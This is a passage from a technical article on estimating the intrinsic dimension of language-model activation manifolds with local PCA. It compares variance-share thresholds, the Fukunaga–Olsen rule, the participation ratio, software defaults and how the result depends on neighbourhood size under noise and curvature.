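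$$Z = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad C_b = \frac{1}{k} Z^{\top} Z = V \, \frac{\Sigma^2}{k} \, V^{\top}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{k}$$

The columns of V are the principal components, and the squared singular values give the shares of variance directly. The documentation of Skigen, another machine-learning library, has the same formula with *n* − 1 as the divisor, which again cancels in the shares. The whole calculation is then short:

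```
for each base point b:
    Y = the k activations nearest to b      # a k × D matrix
    Z = Y - (mean of the rows of Y)
    s = singular values of Z, largest first
    v = s² / sum(s²)                        # shares of variance
    d[b] = smallest q with v[1] + ... + v[q] >= 0.95
report the histogram, mean and median of d
```

An SVD of Z takes on the order of *k*²D operations when *k* is smaller than D, or about 41 million for 100 neighbours and 4,096 coordinates. Building the covariance matrix instead takes about *k*D² operations, or 1.7 billion, and finding its eigenvalues takes about D³, or 69 billion. Another option is to use the *k* × *k* matrix ZZᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ. This is less accurate for very small eigenvalues, but those hardly affect a 95 per cent count.

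Older papers treat the amount of computation as a serious drawback. Bruske and Merényi (1999), in *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Hyperspectral Images*, call conventional PCA computationally hard because the computation grows with the cube of the input dimension. Verveer and Duin (1995), in *An Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimators*, needed 55 seconds on a workstation to run local PCA on 1,000 points in only 20 dimensions, compared with 17 seconds for a method based on distances between neighbours. They warned that the time rises quickly with the dimension, because local PCA computes the eigenvalues of a separate covariance matrix for every region.

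With the SVD, the neighbour search is often slower than the decompositions. Comparing 1,000 base points with 100,000 stored activations takes about 410 billion multiplications at D = 4,096, ten times as many operations as the 1,000 decompositions.

### From many counts to one result

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux average the local counts over all neighbourhoods. The average can be a value that no neighbourhood has. For example, if half the base points give 1 and half give 3, the mean is 2. The median is also unreliable here, because a few extra base points in either group would move it to that group's count. A histogram shows both groups, and the analyst can then check which inputs fall into each.

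Another approach combines the eigenvalues across neighbourhoods, then counts once. Fan, Gu and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation of data by principal component analysis*, add up the largest eigenvalue from every neighbourhood, then the second largest, and so on, and apply their counting rule to the sums. Regions where activations are far apart have larger eigenvalues and so have more influence on the result. Verveer and Duin avoid this by dividing each neighbourhood's eigenvalues by the largest one before averaging, but they point out that combining them assumes roughly the same eigenvalue pattern in every region. In the half-and-half example, if each neighbourhood spreads its variance evenly over its 1 or 3 dimensions and all have the same total variance, both methods give 3 at a 95 per cent threshold, which doesn't reflect the one-dimensional half.

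The choice of base points also affects the summary. A random sample follows the density of the data, so common kinds of input contribute more counts than rare ones. Fan and colleagues instead look for a small collection of neighbourhoods that together contain every point. They start with one neighbourhood per point and check each in turn, dropping it if the remaining neighbourhoods already contain all its points. This reduces the number of decompositions while still using the whole data set.

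Randomly chosen base points often have overlapping neighbourhoods, so their counts are not independent. A standard error calculated as if 1,000 such counts were independent will be too small.

### Where the method comes from

Local PCA dates back at least to Fukunaga and Olsen (1971), whose *An Algorithm for Finding Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data* proposed examining data "in many small subregions" to find the number of parameters that govern it. They noted that the result is usually much lower than the dimension from the standard Karhunen–Loève technique, an older name for what is essentially PCA on the whole dataset. In each region they counted the eigenvalues above a threshold, typically 5 per cent of the largest, rather than using a 95 per cent variance threshold.

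The method depended a lot on the judgement of the person running it. In a comment published later the same year, *Comments on "An Algorithm for Finding Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data"*, Trunk (1971) objected that it relied heavily on "operator interaction", and pointed to a result in the original paper where the indicated dimension changed between regions of five samples and regions of ten. Verveer and Duin later replaced part of the operator's judgement with thresholds from simulated data. Hein and Audibert (2005), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, still listed as drawbacks that the analyst has to find a suitable region size and decide which eigenvalues count as dominant.

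Fan and colleagues tried to make the answer less sensitive to region size by removing noise from the eigenvalues. They find the component *r* at which the running total first passes 95 per cent of the variance, treat the eigenvalues from *r* onwards as noise, and subtract their average from every eigenvalue:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{N - r + 1} \sum_{i=r}^{N} \lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i' = \lambda_i - \hat{\sigma}^2$$

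Here N is the number of eigenvalues, though in practice the average includes at most ten of them. The dimension count comes after this correction and stops at a tenfold drop between consecutive eigenvalues or at 80 per cent of the remaining variance. For the three points on the parabola, *r* is 2 and the noise estimate is 0.5, so the corrected eigenvalues are 5.5 and 0, and the count is 1.

Their tests included 698 images of a head. Each image has 4,096 pixels, so the ambient dimension is the same as for an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The images differ in left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting, so the expected dimension is 3. With neighbourhood sizes from 4 to 40, the average estimate stayed between 2.3 and 3.5. Without the noise correction, the method tended to overestimate the dimension as the neighbourhoods grew.

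In Fan and colleagues' method, the 95 per cent figure therefore marks where the noise begins and does not set the dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, credit Fan and colleagues with the rule that counts components up to a fixed share of the variance, but Fan and colleagues list that rule among the most commonly used criteria for PCA. An analyst who cites their paper for a plain 95 per cent rule is citing a different procedure.

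### Software and its defaults

The best-known implementation is in scikit-dimension, a Python package of dimension estimators introduced in *Scikit-Dimension* (Bac, Mirkes and colleagues, 2021). According to the documentation page for *skdim.id.lPCA*, the package's local PCA class defaults to 100 neighbours and Fukunaga and Olsen's rule, with a threshold of 5 per cent of the largest eigenvalue. Results reported as "local PCA with default settings" from this package are therefore not 95 per cent dimensions.

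Choosing the variance rule with `ver='ratio'` is not enough either, because its threshold, `alphaRatio`, defaults to 0.05. The function then returns the number of components needed for 5 per cent of the variance, which is 1 unless the largest component explains less than that. The source code in a revision by j-bac (2022) counts the running totals below the threshold and adds one, which matches step 6 once the threshold is 0.95:

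```python
import skdim
est = skdim.id.lPCA(ver="ratio", alphaRatio=0.95)
dims = est.fit_transform_pw(X, n_neighbors=100)
```

The methods ending in `_pw`, for "pointwise", find the neighbours of each point and, in the 2022 code, leave out the base point. They also accept a precomputed list of neighbours, which is how to use cosine similarity. The plain `fit` method expects a data set that is already local and runs a single PCA on all of it, so calling it on a full set of activations gives a global estimate, even though the class is named after local PCA.

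The defaults may differ between versions, and scikit-dimension's *Release Notes* stop at version 0.3, from April 2021. pepy.tech's *scikit-dimension* page lists version 0.6.1 with a date of November 2026, and shows that the older 0.3.4 made up 73 per cent of downloads in the last quarter. Setting the rule, the threshold and the number of neighbours explicitly avoids relying on the defaults.

Other packages make different choices. The R function documented in Johnsson's *Local Dimension Estimation with PCA* requires the user to name a rule and has no plain variance-share option. In tdhook, a Python library, local PCA uses the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. It sets *k* to "auto", which for the library's distance-based estimator means the square root of the number of points. General PCA functions can also count components, one neighbourhood at a time. JuliaStats' *Principal Component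 Analysis* documentation gives a default of 99 per cent of the variance. In scikit-learn, setting `n_components=0.95` with the full SVD solver selects the number of components by variance share, according to the copy of its code in watex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*.

| Software | Finds the neighbours | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-dimension, pointwise methods | Yes, 100 | Eigenvalues above 5% of the largest |
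| Johnsson's R function | No | None; the user must choose |
| tdhook | Yes, "auto" | Largest gap between eigenvalues |
| JuliaStats PCA | No | 99% of the variance |
| scikit-learn PCA | No | Keeps all components |

These defaults give different counts even for the three points from the parabola. The second eigenvalue is 8.3 per cent of the first, so the scikit-dimension rule gives 2 dimensions. The only gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the tdhook rule gives 1.

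Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that local PCA with Fukunaga and Olsen's 5 per cent rule often outperformed most of the other estimators they tested, although many comparative studies omit it because the threshold seems arbitrary. Their result supports the default in scikit-dimension but does not apply to a 95 per cent variance threshold, which can give a different count from the same eigenvalues.

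## What the 95 per cent threshold counts and misses

Whether the 95 per cent dimension equals the intrinsic dimension d depends on how the variance is divided among the components. Suppose that the first d principal components of a neighbourhood run along the manifold and the rest point away from it. The count is then correct if the components off the manifold hold at most 5 per cent of the variance, and adding the smallest component along the manifold takes their share above 5 per cent:

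$$\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} \lambda_i \;\le\; 0.05 \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i \;<\; \sum_{i=d}^{D} \lambda_i$$

If the first inequality fails, the count is too high, usually because of curvature, noise or other concepts that vary in the same activations. If the second fails, the count is too low, which can happen even on flat data with no noise.

### A convention about variance

The geometry of manifolds gives no reason to discard 5 per cent of the variance rather than some other share, and analysts use thresholds of 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent in much the same way. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) treats 90 and 95 per cent as equally reasonable fixed values for small problems. Binnie and colleagues warn that the output of local PCA can be very sensitive to the chosen threshold. *DANCo* (2012), which proposes a rival estimator based on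 angles and distances, repeats the stronger criticism that PCA-based estimates are unreliable because they depend too much on noise and parameter settings.

In *Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance*, Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2021) prove that counting components up to a fixed share of the variance gives the correct dimension with high probability if the neighbourhoods are small enough and the sample is dense enough. Binnie and colleagues cite this result as validating the method. However, the theorem requires the discarded share of the variance to be less than 1/(2D), where D is the ambient dimension, so it covers a 95 per cent threshold only when D is below 10. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the threshold must be above 99.988 per cent.

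This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a 95 per cent threshold can still give the right answer in 4,096 dimensions. One step of the proof requires only that the discarded share be below 1/(2d), which 5 per cent satisfies for any intrinsic dimension d up to 9, but it also requires the eigenvalues to match those of a flat, uniform ball almost exactly. For D = 4,096 and a ball of radius 1, the distance between the two lists of eigenvalues must be no more than about 0.00025. Neighbourhoods of real activations are unlikely to match that closely.

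Raising the threshold to 99.988 per cent would not help in practice, because the count would then include almost every component with any variance.

### One spectrum, several counts

Suppose a neighbourhood has two eigenvalues of 4, ten of 0.1, and the rest zero. The total variance is 9. The first two components hold 8/9 of it, or 88.9 per cent, and each small one adds another 1.1 percentage points. An 80 per cent threshold therefore gives an estimated dimension of 2. Reaching 95 per cent also takes six of the small components, which raises the estimate to 8. Reaching 99 per cent takes all ten, which raises it to 12.

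The Fukunaga–Olsen cut-off, 5 per cent of the largest eigenvalue, is 0.2 here, so that rule gives 2.

The participation ratio has no cut-off. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{9^2}{2 \times 4^2 + 10 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{81}{32.1} \approx 2.52$$

The participation ratio of *d* equal eigenvalues is *d*. Squaring the eigenvalues gives the large ones most of the weight, so the ten small ones together add only about half a dimension.

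The table applies the same rules to a strip five times as long as it is wide and to a 100-dimensional ball, both flat and without noise.

| Rule | Two eigenvalues of 4, ten of 0.1 | Strip, 5 by 1 | 100-dimensional ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the total | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 95% of the total | 8 | 1 | 95 |
| 99% of the total | 12 | 2 | 99 |
| Above 5% of the largest | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 2.52 | 1.08 | 100 |

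For the first spectrum, the manifold has two dimensions if the ten small eigenvalues come from noise, and twelve if they reflect real directions along which the activations vary little. The 95 per cent rule gives 8, which is wrong in either case, because it counts six of the ten equal eigenvalues and leaves out the other four. The count is also sensitive to the threshold, falling to 7 at 94 per cent and rising to 9 at 96 per cent.

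Binnie and colleagues list several other rules. Kaiser's rule counts eigenvalues above the mean, and Jolliffe's softer version counts those above 70 per cent of it. The broken-stick rule compares the eigenvalues with the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick, though Binnie and colleagues see no theoretical basis for this choice. For this spectrum, all three rules give 2 if the ambient space has 12 dimensions, but 12 if it has 4,096, because thousands of zero eigenvalues lower the values used for comparison. The variance-share rules, the Fukunaga–Olsen rule and the participation ratio avoid this problem because extra zeros do not change their results.

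### The two 5 per cent rules

The rule that keeps components with more than 5 per cent of the largest component's variance is easy to confuse with the rule that keeps 95 per cent of the total variance, since the second rule discards 5 per cent of the total. The scikit-dimension package adds to the confusion because its default is 0.05 for both rules.

The two rules nearly coincide when only two eigenvalues are nonzero. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule counts the second eigenvalue if it is more than 1/20 of the first, and the 95 per cent rule counts it if it is more than 1/19. Trying both on a toy example in the plane may therefore show no difference.

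The Fukunaga–Olsen rule and the 95 per cent rule give different dimensions when there are many small eigenvalues, because the first compares each eigenvalue with 5 per cent of the largest and the second adds them up. A neighbourhood of 100 activations can have up to 99 nonzero eigenvalues. If two of them are 4 and the other 97 are 0.04, each small eigenvalue is only 1 per cent of the largest, so the Fukunaga–Olsen rule gives 2. But the small eigenvalues together account for about a third of the variance, so the 95 per cent rule gives 85. The participation ratio is about 4.4. If a paper reports only "local PCA with a 5 per cent threshold", readers can't tell which rule it used, and in this example the dimension could be either 2 or 85.

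### Undercounting on flat data without noise

A uniform strip of length *L* and width *W* has variance *L*²/12 along its length and *W*²/12 across it. The first component's share reaches 95 per cent when

$$\frac{L^2}{L^2 + W^2} \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{L}{W} \ge \sqrt{19} \approx 4.36$$

Under the 95 per cent threshold, a strip more than 4.36 times as long as it is wide counts as one-dimensional, even though its intrinsic dimension is 2. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule gives the same wrong result when the ratio exceeds about 4.47.

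The estimate depends on the shape of the neighbourhood, not of the whole manifold. A neighbourhood much smaller than the strip's width is roughly a disc if the base point is away from the edges, and local PCA correctly gives 2. But if the strip is sparsely sampled, the nearest neighbours may reach from one side to the other and much further along it. Local PCA could then give 1 for the sheet of event dates and durations that Tiblias and colleagues found, if the neighbours were spread more than 4.36 times as far in one direction as in the other.

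The error can be larger when there are more dimensions. For example, if each side of a flat box is half as long as the one before, each variance is a quarter of the previous one. The first two components then hold about 94 per cent of the variance and the first three about 98 per cent. The 95 per cent threshold therefore gives a dimension of 3 whether the box has four dimensions or 100.

When the variance is equal in all *d* directions, the errors are smaller. Each component holds 1/*d* of the variance, so the 95 per cent dimension is 0.95*d*, rounded up to a whole number. The estimate equals *d* up to *d* = 19, where 18 components hold only 94.7 per cent of the variance. At *d* = 20, 19 components hold exactly 95 per cent, so the estimate is 19, and at *d* = 100 it is 95.

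A low count may therefore mean that the manifold has few dimensions, or that it has more but some contribute little variance within the neighbourhood. The eigenvalues beyond the threshold help to distinguish these cases, so it is worth reporting the whole spectrum, or at least the counts at several thresholds, alongside the 95 per cent dimension.

### Comparing the eigenvalues with those of a ball

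Another approach uses no threshold and instead picks the dimension that would best explain the eigenvalues. For points spread uniformly in a flat *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1, the mean squared distance from the centre is *d*/(*d* + 2). By symmetry, each of the *d* directions contributes equally to this, so the covariance matrix has *d* eigenvalues of 1/(*d* + 2) and the rest are zero.

Gilbert and O'Neill (2023), in *CA-PCA*, describe a rule based on this pattern, which they credit to Lim and colleagues. For a neighbourhood of radius *r*, it divides the eigenvalues by *r*² and picks the dimension *q* whose ideal pattern is nearest:

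$$\hat{d} = \underset{1 \le q \le D}{\arg\min} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{q} \left( \frac{\lambda_i}{r^2} - \frac{1}{q+2} \right)^2 + \sum_{i=q+1}^{D} \left( \frac{\lambda_i}{r^2} \right)^2 \right]$$

In practice, *r* can be the distance from the base point to its furthest neighbour, as in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's version.

For the spectrum with two eigenvalues of 4 and ten of 0.1, *r* is 4, the radius of a disc with variance 4 in each direction. Rescaling gives two eigenvalues of 0.25 and ten of 0.00625. Their distance from the ideal pattern is 0.26 for one dimension, 0.02 for two and 0.21 for three, so the estimate is 2.

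According to Gilbert and O'Neill, one advantage of the rule is that it needs no arbitrary cut-off or human judgement. It also gives 100 for an ideal 100-dimensional ball, where the 95 per cent rule gives 95. However, the margin for error shrinks as the dimension grows. By a formula in Lim and colleagues, the distance between ideal patterns falls from 0.26 for one and two dimensions to about 0.01 for 100 and 101.

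The rule also relies on the neighbourhood being round and evenly filled, and it does worse than the 95 per cent threshold on the strip. If *r* is the distance from the strip's centre to a corner, the estimate falls to 1 once the strip is about 1.5 times as long as it is wide. So the rule is better suited to many directions of equal extent than to a few of unequal extent. For manifolds that bend into many dimensions, *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) attributes local PCA's overestimates to the comparison of eigenvalues itself, which suggests that a better cut-off would not be enough to correct them.

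### A threshold that depends on the number of classes

Aitken and colleagues could test these rules against a theoretical prediction. They trained recurrent neural networks to sort texts into N classes. These networks process a text one word at a time, updating an activation called the hidden state. Only the relative evidence for each class affects the answer, so a network needs to track only N − 1 numbers. The hidden states should then fill a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four.

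They expected a fixed threshold to fail as the number of classes, N, grew, so they also tried a threshold of N/(N + 1), which is 75 per cent for three classes and 91 per cent for ten. This works because, with N − 1 equal eigenvalues, leaving out one component discards 1/(N − 1) of the variance, which is always more than the 1/(N + 1) that the threshold allows. The threshold reaches 95 per cent at 19 classes and is higher for more classes.

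Aitken and colleagues tested networks with two to ten classes on artificial texts, averaging over ten training runs for each number of classes. Despite their concern about fixed thresholds, the 95 per cent rule and the participation ratio matched the predicted dimension best. The test could not show the breakdown they expected, because ten classes need only nine dimensions and the 95 per cent rule correctly counts up to 19 dimensions of equal variance.

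The good result also depends on the shape of the data. The two best measures applied PCA to the whole set of points. This works for a triangle or a tetrahedron because these shapes are flat, so the number of dimensions they span equals their intrinsic dimension. Aitken and colleagues expect both measures to fail for strongly curved manifolds and suggest computing the participation ratio within neighbourhoods instead.

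The N/(N + 1) rule is hard to apply to most feature manifolds, since a concept such as colour or time of year has no fixed number of classes. Even where there are classes, N − 1 is only an upper limit on the dimension. In networks that predicted ratings from one to five stars, two dimensions held more than 98 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. Aitken and colleagues interpret these dimensions roughly as how positive and how strongly worded a review is.

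### Variance is not importance

A more basic objection is that a direction with little variance may still have a large effect on what the network does. Suppose two components have variances of 4 and 0.1, and a later layer multiplies the second by 10 and adds it to the first. The second component holds only 2.4 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the 95 per cent dimension is 1. But multiplying it by 10 raises its variance 100-fold, to 10, which is 71 per cent of the variance of the sum.

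Training could also change the 95 per cent dimension without changing the network's behaviour. If the activations form a square patch and the next layer applies a linear map to them, shrinking one side of the square to a fifth of its length and multiplying the corresponding weights by 5 leaves the layer's output unchanged. The patch still has two dimensions, but its 95 per cent dimension falls from 2 to 1 because a count based on variance depends on the scale of each direction.

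The threshold can also miss directions that few activations use. If 99 of 100 neighbours lie along a line and the last one sits two standard deviations to the side of it, the sideways direction holds less than 4 per cent of the variance. The threshold therefore leaves it out of the dimension count, even if that one activation leads to a completely different output.

Conversely, the outlier coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found were very large but not the most important to the models' predictions.

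Studies of compression offer some indirect evidence about low-variance directions. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, removed the lowest-variance components from text embeddings and checked which nearest neighbours survived. For MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 384 dimensions, removing the last 128 components replaced an average of 28 per cent of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours. Items with more of their squared length in the remaining components tended to lose fewer neighbours. Explained variance is an average, so components that explain 95 per cent of the variance in a neighbourhood can capture much less for some of its members.

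The effect on a practical task was smaller. When Loganathan and colleagues kept 128 of the 384 components, a 0-to-1 score for ranking scientific documents fell by 0.034. When they kept 32, it fell by 0.192. Low-variance components carry some useful information, but these results do not show that any particular one has a large effect on a network's output.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) compared the intrinsic dimension of each layer in nine models with how well the layer's activations predicted people's brain responses to spoken stories. Dimension estimated from distances between neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.72 with prediction accuracy for fMRI scans, and linear estimators gave weaker results. The choice of estimator can therefore matter when researchers use dimension as a clue to what a layer does, although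 predicting brain responses is different from affecting the model's own output.

Defenders of local PCA usually say that it describes how activations are arranged, and that finding out which directions the network uses takes a separate causal test. This is fair, but it means that a 95 per cent dimension of 2 shows only that two directions hold most of the local variance, which doesn't establish that the network uses two variables.

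Aitken and colleagues also analysed how their networks worked, separately from the variance count. They approximated the update of the hidden state by a linear map near points where the state barely changes, and calculated how long a small displacement in each direction would last. A displacement that is multiplied by 0.5 at each step fades within a few words, while one multiplied by 0.99 lasts for about 100. In networks with three classes, only two directions preserved information for about the length of a document, and both lay in the plane that held most of the variance. In these networks, PCA counted as many directions as the network used to store evidence.

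## Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

The counts also depend on how much of the manifold a neighbourhood takes in. The analyst sets this either as a number of neighbours, *k*, or as a radius. In a very small neighbourhood, the activations differ mostly in ways that have nothing to do with the manifold, and this unrelated variation points in thousands of directions. In a very large one, the manifold bends away from its tangent space, and the bend takes up a component of its own. Both errors raise the 95 per cent dimension, so a high count does not reveal whether the neighbourhood was too small or too large. (A handful of neighbours can also push the count down, because they span too few dimensions.)

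### How the eigenvalues change with the radius

Suppose the points in a neighbourhood are spread evenly over a *d*-dimensional ball of radius *h* in the tangent space, and every coordinate also has independent noise of variance σ². Noise here means any part of an activation that does not depend on its position on the manifold, such as the effect of the surrounding text's topic.

A ball of radius 1 has variance 1/(*d* + 2) in each of its directions, so a ball of radius *h* has *h*²/(*d* + 2). Adding the noise gives the *d* tangent eigenvalues:

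$$\lambda_{\text{tangent}} = \sigma^2 + \frac{h^2}{d+2}$$

In the normal directions, a smooth manifold leaves its tangent space by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the base point. The variance of that amount grows with the fourth power of *h*. Each of the D − *d* normal eigenvalues is therefore

$$\lambda_{\text{normal},\,i} = \sigma^2 + h^4 \mu_i$$

where μᵢ depends only on how sharply the manifold curves in direction *i*. On a circle of radius 1, a point at distance *t* along the tangent lies about *t*²/2 away from it. With *t* spread evenly between −*h* and *h*,

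$$\mu h^4 = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{h^4}{5} - \frac{h^4}{9}\right) = \frac{h^4}{45}$$

Of the three contributions, only the noise stays the same as the radius grows.

### The range of radii that works

The 95 per cent rule returns *d* if the normal directions hold at most 5 per cent of the total variance, which is 1/19 of the variance in the tangent directions. (The rule's other requirement, that dropping a tangent direction must lose more than 5 per cent, holds automatically for a round neighbourhood with *d* up to 19.) Write N = (D − *d*)σ² for the total noise in the normal directions and M for the sum of the μᵢ. The condition is then

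$$N + M h^4 \;\le\; \frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{d\,h^2}{d+2} + d\sigma^2\right)$$

When D is much larger than *d*, the last term is tiny compared with N. Dropping it leaves

$$N + M h^4 \le c\,h^2, \qquad c = \frac{d}{19(d+2)}$$

This is a quadratic inequality in *h*², and its solutions lie between two limits:

$$\frac{c - \sqrt{c^2 - 4MN}}{2M} \;\le\; h^2 \;\le\; \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 - 4MN}}{2M}$$

Noise sets the lower limit on the radius, and curvature sets the upper limit. A workable radius exists only if *c*² ≥ 4MN. If the noise and curvature are too large together, no radius makes the rule return *d*, however many activations the analyst collects.

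For the unit circle, *c* is 1/57 and M is 1/45, so N can be at most 0.0035. The typical length of the noise vector is the square root of N, so it must stay below 0.059, or about 6 per cent of the circle's radius. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the noise in each coordinate must then have a standard deviation of less than a thousandth of the radius. If the noise length is 3 per cent of the radius, the rule returns 1 for arcs between roughly 27 and 95 degrees. These figures are calculated for an ideal shape, not measured in a network.

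The noise in individual activations probably far exceeds this limit. In the character-count example, an idealised helix captured at most 34 per cent of the variance across tokens. If a circle accounted for a third of the variance and noise for the rest, the noise length would be 1.4 times the radius, or 24 times the limit. Averaging *n* activations for each value divides N by *n*, so bringing the noise within the limit would take at least 580 activations per value. This comparison is rough, because some of the variance the helix missed came from the curve's true shape rather than noise, but it may explain why researchers see clean curves in averages and seldom in single tokens.

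### Arcs, weekdays and months

Without noise, an arc of a circle can be worked out exactly. If the arc reaches an angle *a* to either side of its midpoint, the variances along and across the tangent are

$$V_{\text{along}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin 2a}{2a}\right), \qquad V_{\text{across}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sin 2a}{2a}\right) - \frac{\sin^2 a}{a^2}$$

On an evenly sampled circle, the share of variance perpendicular to the tangent is 1.8 per cent for a 60-degree arc, 4.1 per cent for 90 degrees and 15.9 per cent for 180 degrees. It reaches 5 per cent at just under 100 degrees, so the 95 per cent threshold gives a dimension of 1 for shorter arcs and 2 for longer ones. The estimate is correct as long as the neighbourhood holds less than about 28 per cent of the points.

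A curve that winds through more dimensions needs a much smaller neighbourhood. One of the test cases in Gilbert and O'Neill is a closed curve in eight dimensions, whose coordinates are the cosines and sines of θ, 2θ, 3θ and 4θ. By the same calculation, the 95 per cent dimension of this curve rises to 2 once the neighbourhood covers about 29 degrees of θ, or 8 per cent of the curve. With 100 evenly spaced points, that is eight neighbours. The curves that language models use for character counts and dates also bend into several dimensions, so the circle's limit of 28 per cent is probably too high for them.

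When a feature has only a few distinct values, even the smallest useful neighbourhood can be too large. If the averages for the seven weekdays are equally spaced around a unit circle, three adjacent ones, such as Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, lie at −51.4, 0 and 51.4 degrees. Their variance is 0.408 along the tangent and 0.032 across it. Since 7.2 per cent of the variance lies across the tangent, local PCA needs two components to reach the 95 per cent threshold and gives a dimension of 2. Two points always give a dimension of 1, whatever the shape, so no neighbourhood of weekday averages can provide evidence for a one-dimensional curve.

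The estimate is slightly better for the twelve months. Three adjacent months have 2.3 per cent of their variance perpendicular to the tangent, which gives an estimated dimension of 1, but four have 5.6 per cent, which gives 2. On an evenly spaced circle, three neighbouring averages give an estimate of 1 only if the circle has at least nine values.

### Neighbourhood size in simulations

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested how the neighbourhood size *k* affects several estimators. They drew 1,000 points without noise from a 5-dimensional sphere in a 10-dimensional space and ran the estimators with *k* from 5 to 750, repeating each setting on 100 fresh samples. The local PCA estimate rose as *k* grew, while the estimates from three methods based on distances between neighbours fell. All of the estimates were fairly stable for *k* between 20 and 50.

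That range does not carry over to the 95 per cent rule, because the experiment used the Fukunaga–Olsen rule, which responds to curvature at a very different scale. For perfectly sampled caps of a 5-dimensional sphere, a calculation like the one for arcs shows that the estimate changes from 5 to 6 when the cap covers about 3 per cent of the sphere under the Fukunaga–Olsen rule, and about 43 per cent under the 95 per cent rule. Out of 1,000 points, that is 30 neighbours compared with 430. The 95 per cent rule needs a much larger cap because the sphere bends in only one direction, whose variance is small next to the sum of the five tangent variances. The sphere spans only six dimensions, so no neighbourhood could have given an estimate above 6.

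In a second experiment, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux changed the sphere's radius from 0.01 to 100 and kept the number of points and *k* the same. The estimates barely differed. A small sphere curves more, but a point's 100 nearest neighbours are closer together, so they cover the same fraction of the sphere. The size of the neighbourhood relative to the curvature determines the error, as it does for the arc. When the researchers added noise, estimates on the smaller sphere deteriorated faster, as the product MN in the condition above would suggest.

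Collecting more points while keeping *k* small shrinks every neighbourhood, which reduces the error from curvature but increases the error from noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's comparisons across shapes show both effects. On a noiseless helix, which has one dimension, the local PCA estimate fell from 2.75 with 500 points to 1.00 with 2,000. On the 5-dimensional sphere with a noise variance of 0.01 in each coordinate, the same increase in sample size raised the estimate from 7.2 to 8.4. These runs also used the Fukunaga–Olsen rule, with *k* chosen separately for each data set.

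### Finding the tangent space despite noise

A related question is how accurately local PCA finds the tangent directions themselves. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2018), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, treat the noise and the curvature as disturbances of the covariance matrix that a flat, clean neighbourhood would have. They then bound the angle between the true tangent space and the one that PCA returns. The bound is a fraction whose numerator shrinks as the neighbourhood gains points. Leaving out corrections for finite samples, its denominator is

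$$\delta = \frac{h^2}{d+2}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{K}h^2}{2(d+2)(d+4)}\right) - \left(\sqrt{D-d} + \sqrt{d}\right)\sigma^2$$

The first fraction is the variance along one tangent direction. The bracket after it reduces this variance to allow for curvature, and the last term subtracts the effect of noise. 𝒦 measures the total curvature and equals 2 for the unit circle, so curvature takes away *h*⁴/45, the same quantity as before. If δ is close to zero, the estimated space may contain a direction perpendicular to the true one. The requirement that δ be positive at some radius limits the product of curvature and noise:

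$$\mathcal{K}\sigma^2 < \frac{d+4}{2\left(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{D-d}\right)}$$

Kaslovsky and Meyer call this a geometric uncertainty principle. It has the same form as *c*² ≥ 4MN, but noise enters through the square root of the number of normal directions, whereas the 95 per cent rule adds up the noise in all of them. The difference is large when there are thousands of dimensions. On the unit circle with D = 4,096 and *h* = 0.6, δ stays positive until the noise length reaches about 2.7 times the radius, while the 95 per cent rule fails at 0.059 times the radius. Given enough points and the right neighbours, PCA can therefore find the tangent line in data where the 95 per cent dimension is far too high. The tangent eigenvalue has to stand out from each noise eigenvalue for PCA to find the line, but it has to outweigh their sum for the 95 per cent rule to work.

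Noise can also make it hard to identify the right neighbours. The radius *h* describes positions on the manifold, but the analyst can measure only the distances between noisy activations. Kaslovsky and Meyer show that noise adds σ²D on average to a neighbour's squared distance from a clean base point. If the base point is also noisy, the average increase is 2σ²D. When this increase is much larger than *h*², the nearest activations are mostly those with similar noise, and they may come from distant parts of the manifold.

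Their simulations match the expected pattern. They drew 1.25 million points from 3-dimensional surfaces in a 20-dimensional space. On a flat surface with noise, the error in the estimated tangent space fell steadily as the neighbourhood grew. On a curved surface without noise, it rose, and on a curved surface with noise, it fell and then rose. The radius that minimised their error bound was close to the one that minimised the actual error, or lay in a range where the error hardly changed.

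The radius could be chosen by minimising the bound, but the formula requires the intrinsic dimension *d*. In a test with a 4-dimensional surface, Kaslovsky and Meyer entered wrong dimensions from 1 to 7, and the recommended radius varied from near the best value to almost the size of the whole surface. Wrong values for the noise or for the smaller curvatures mattered much less. The method is therefore circular for estimating *d*, but it could check a proposed *d*. If the proposed value is right, local PCA at the radius recommended for it should return the same value.

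### Correcting for curvature

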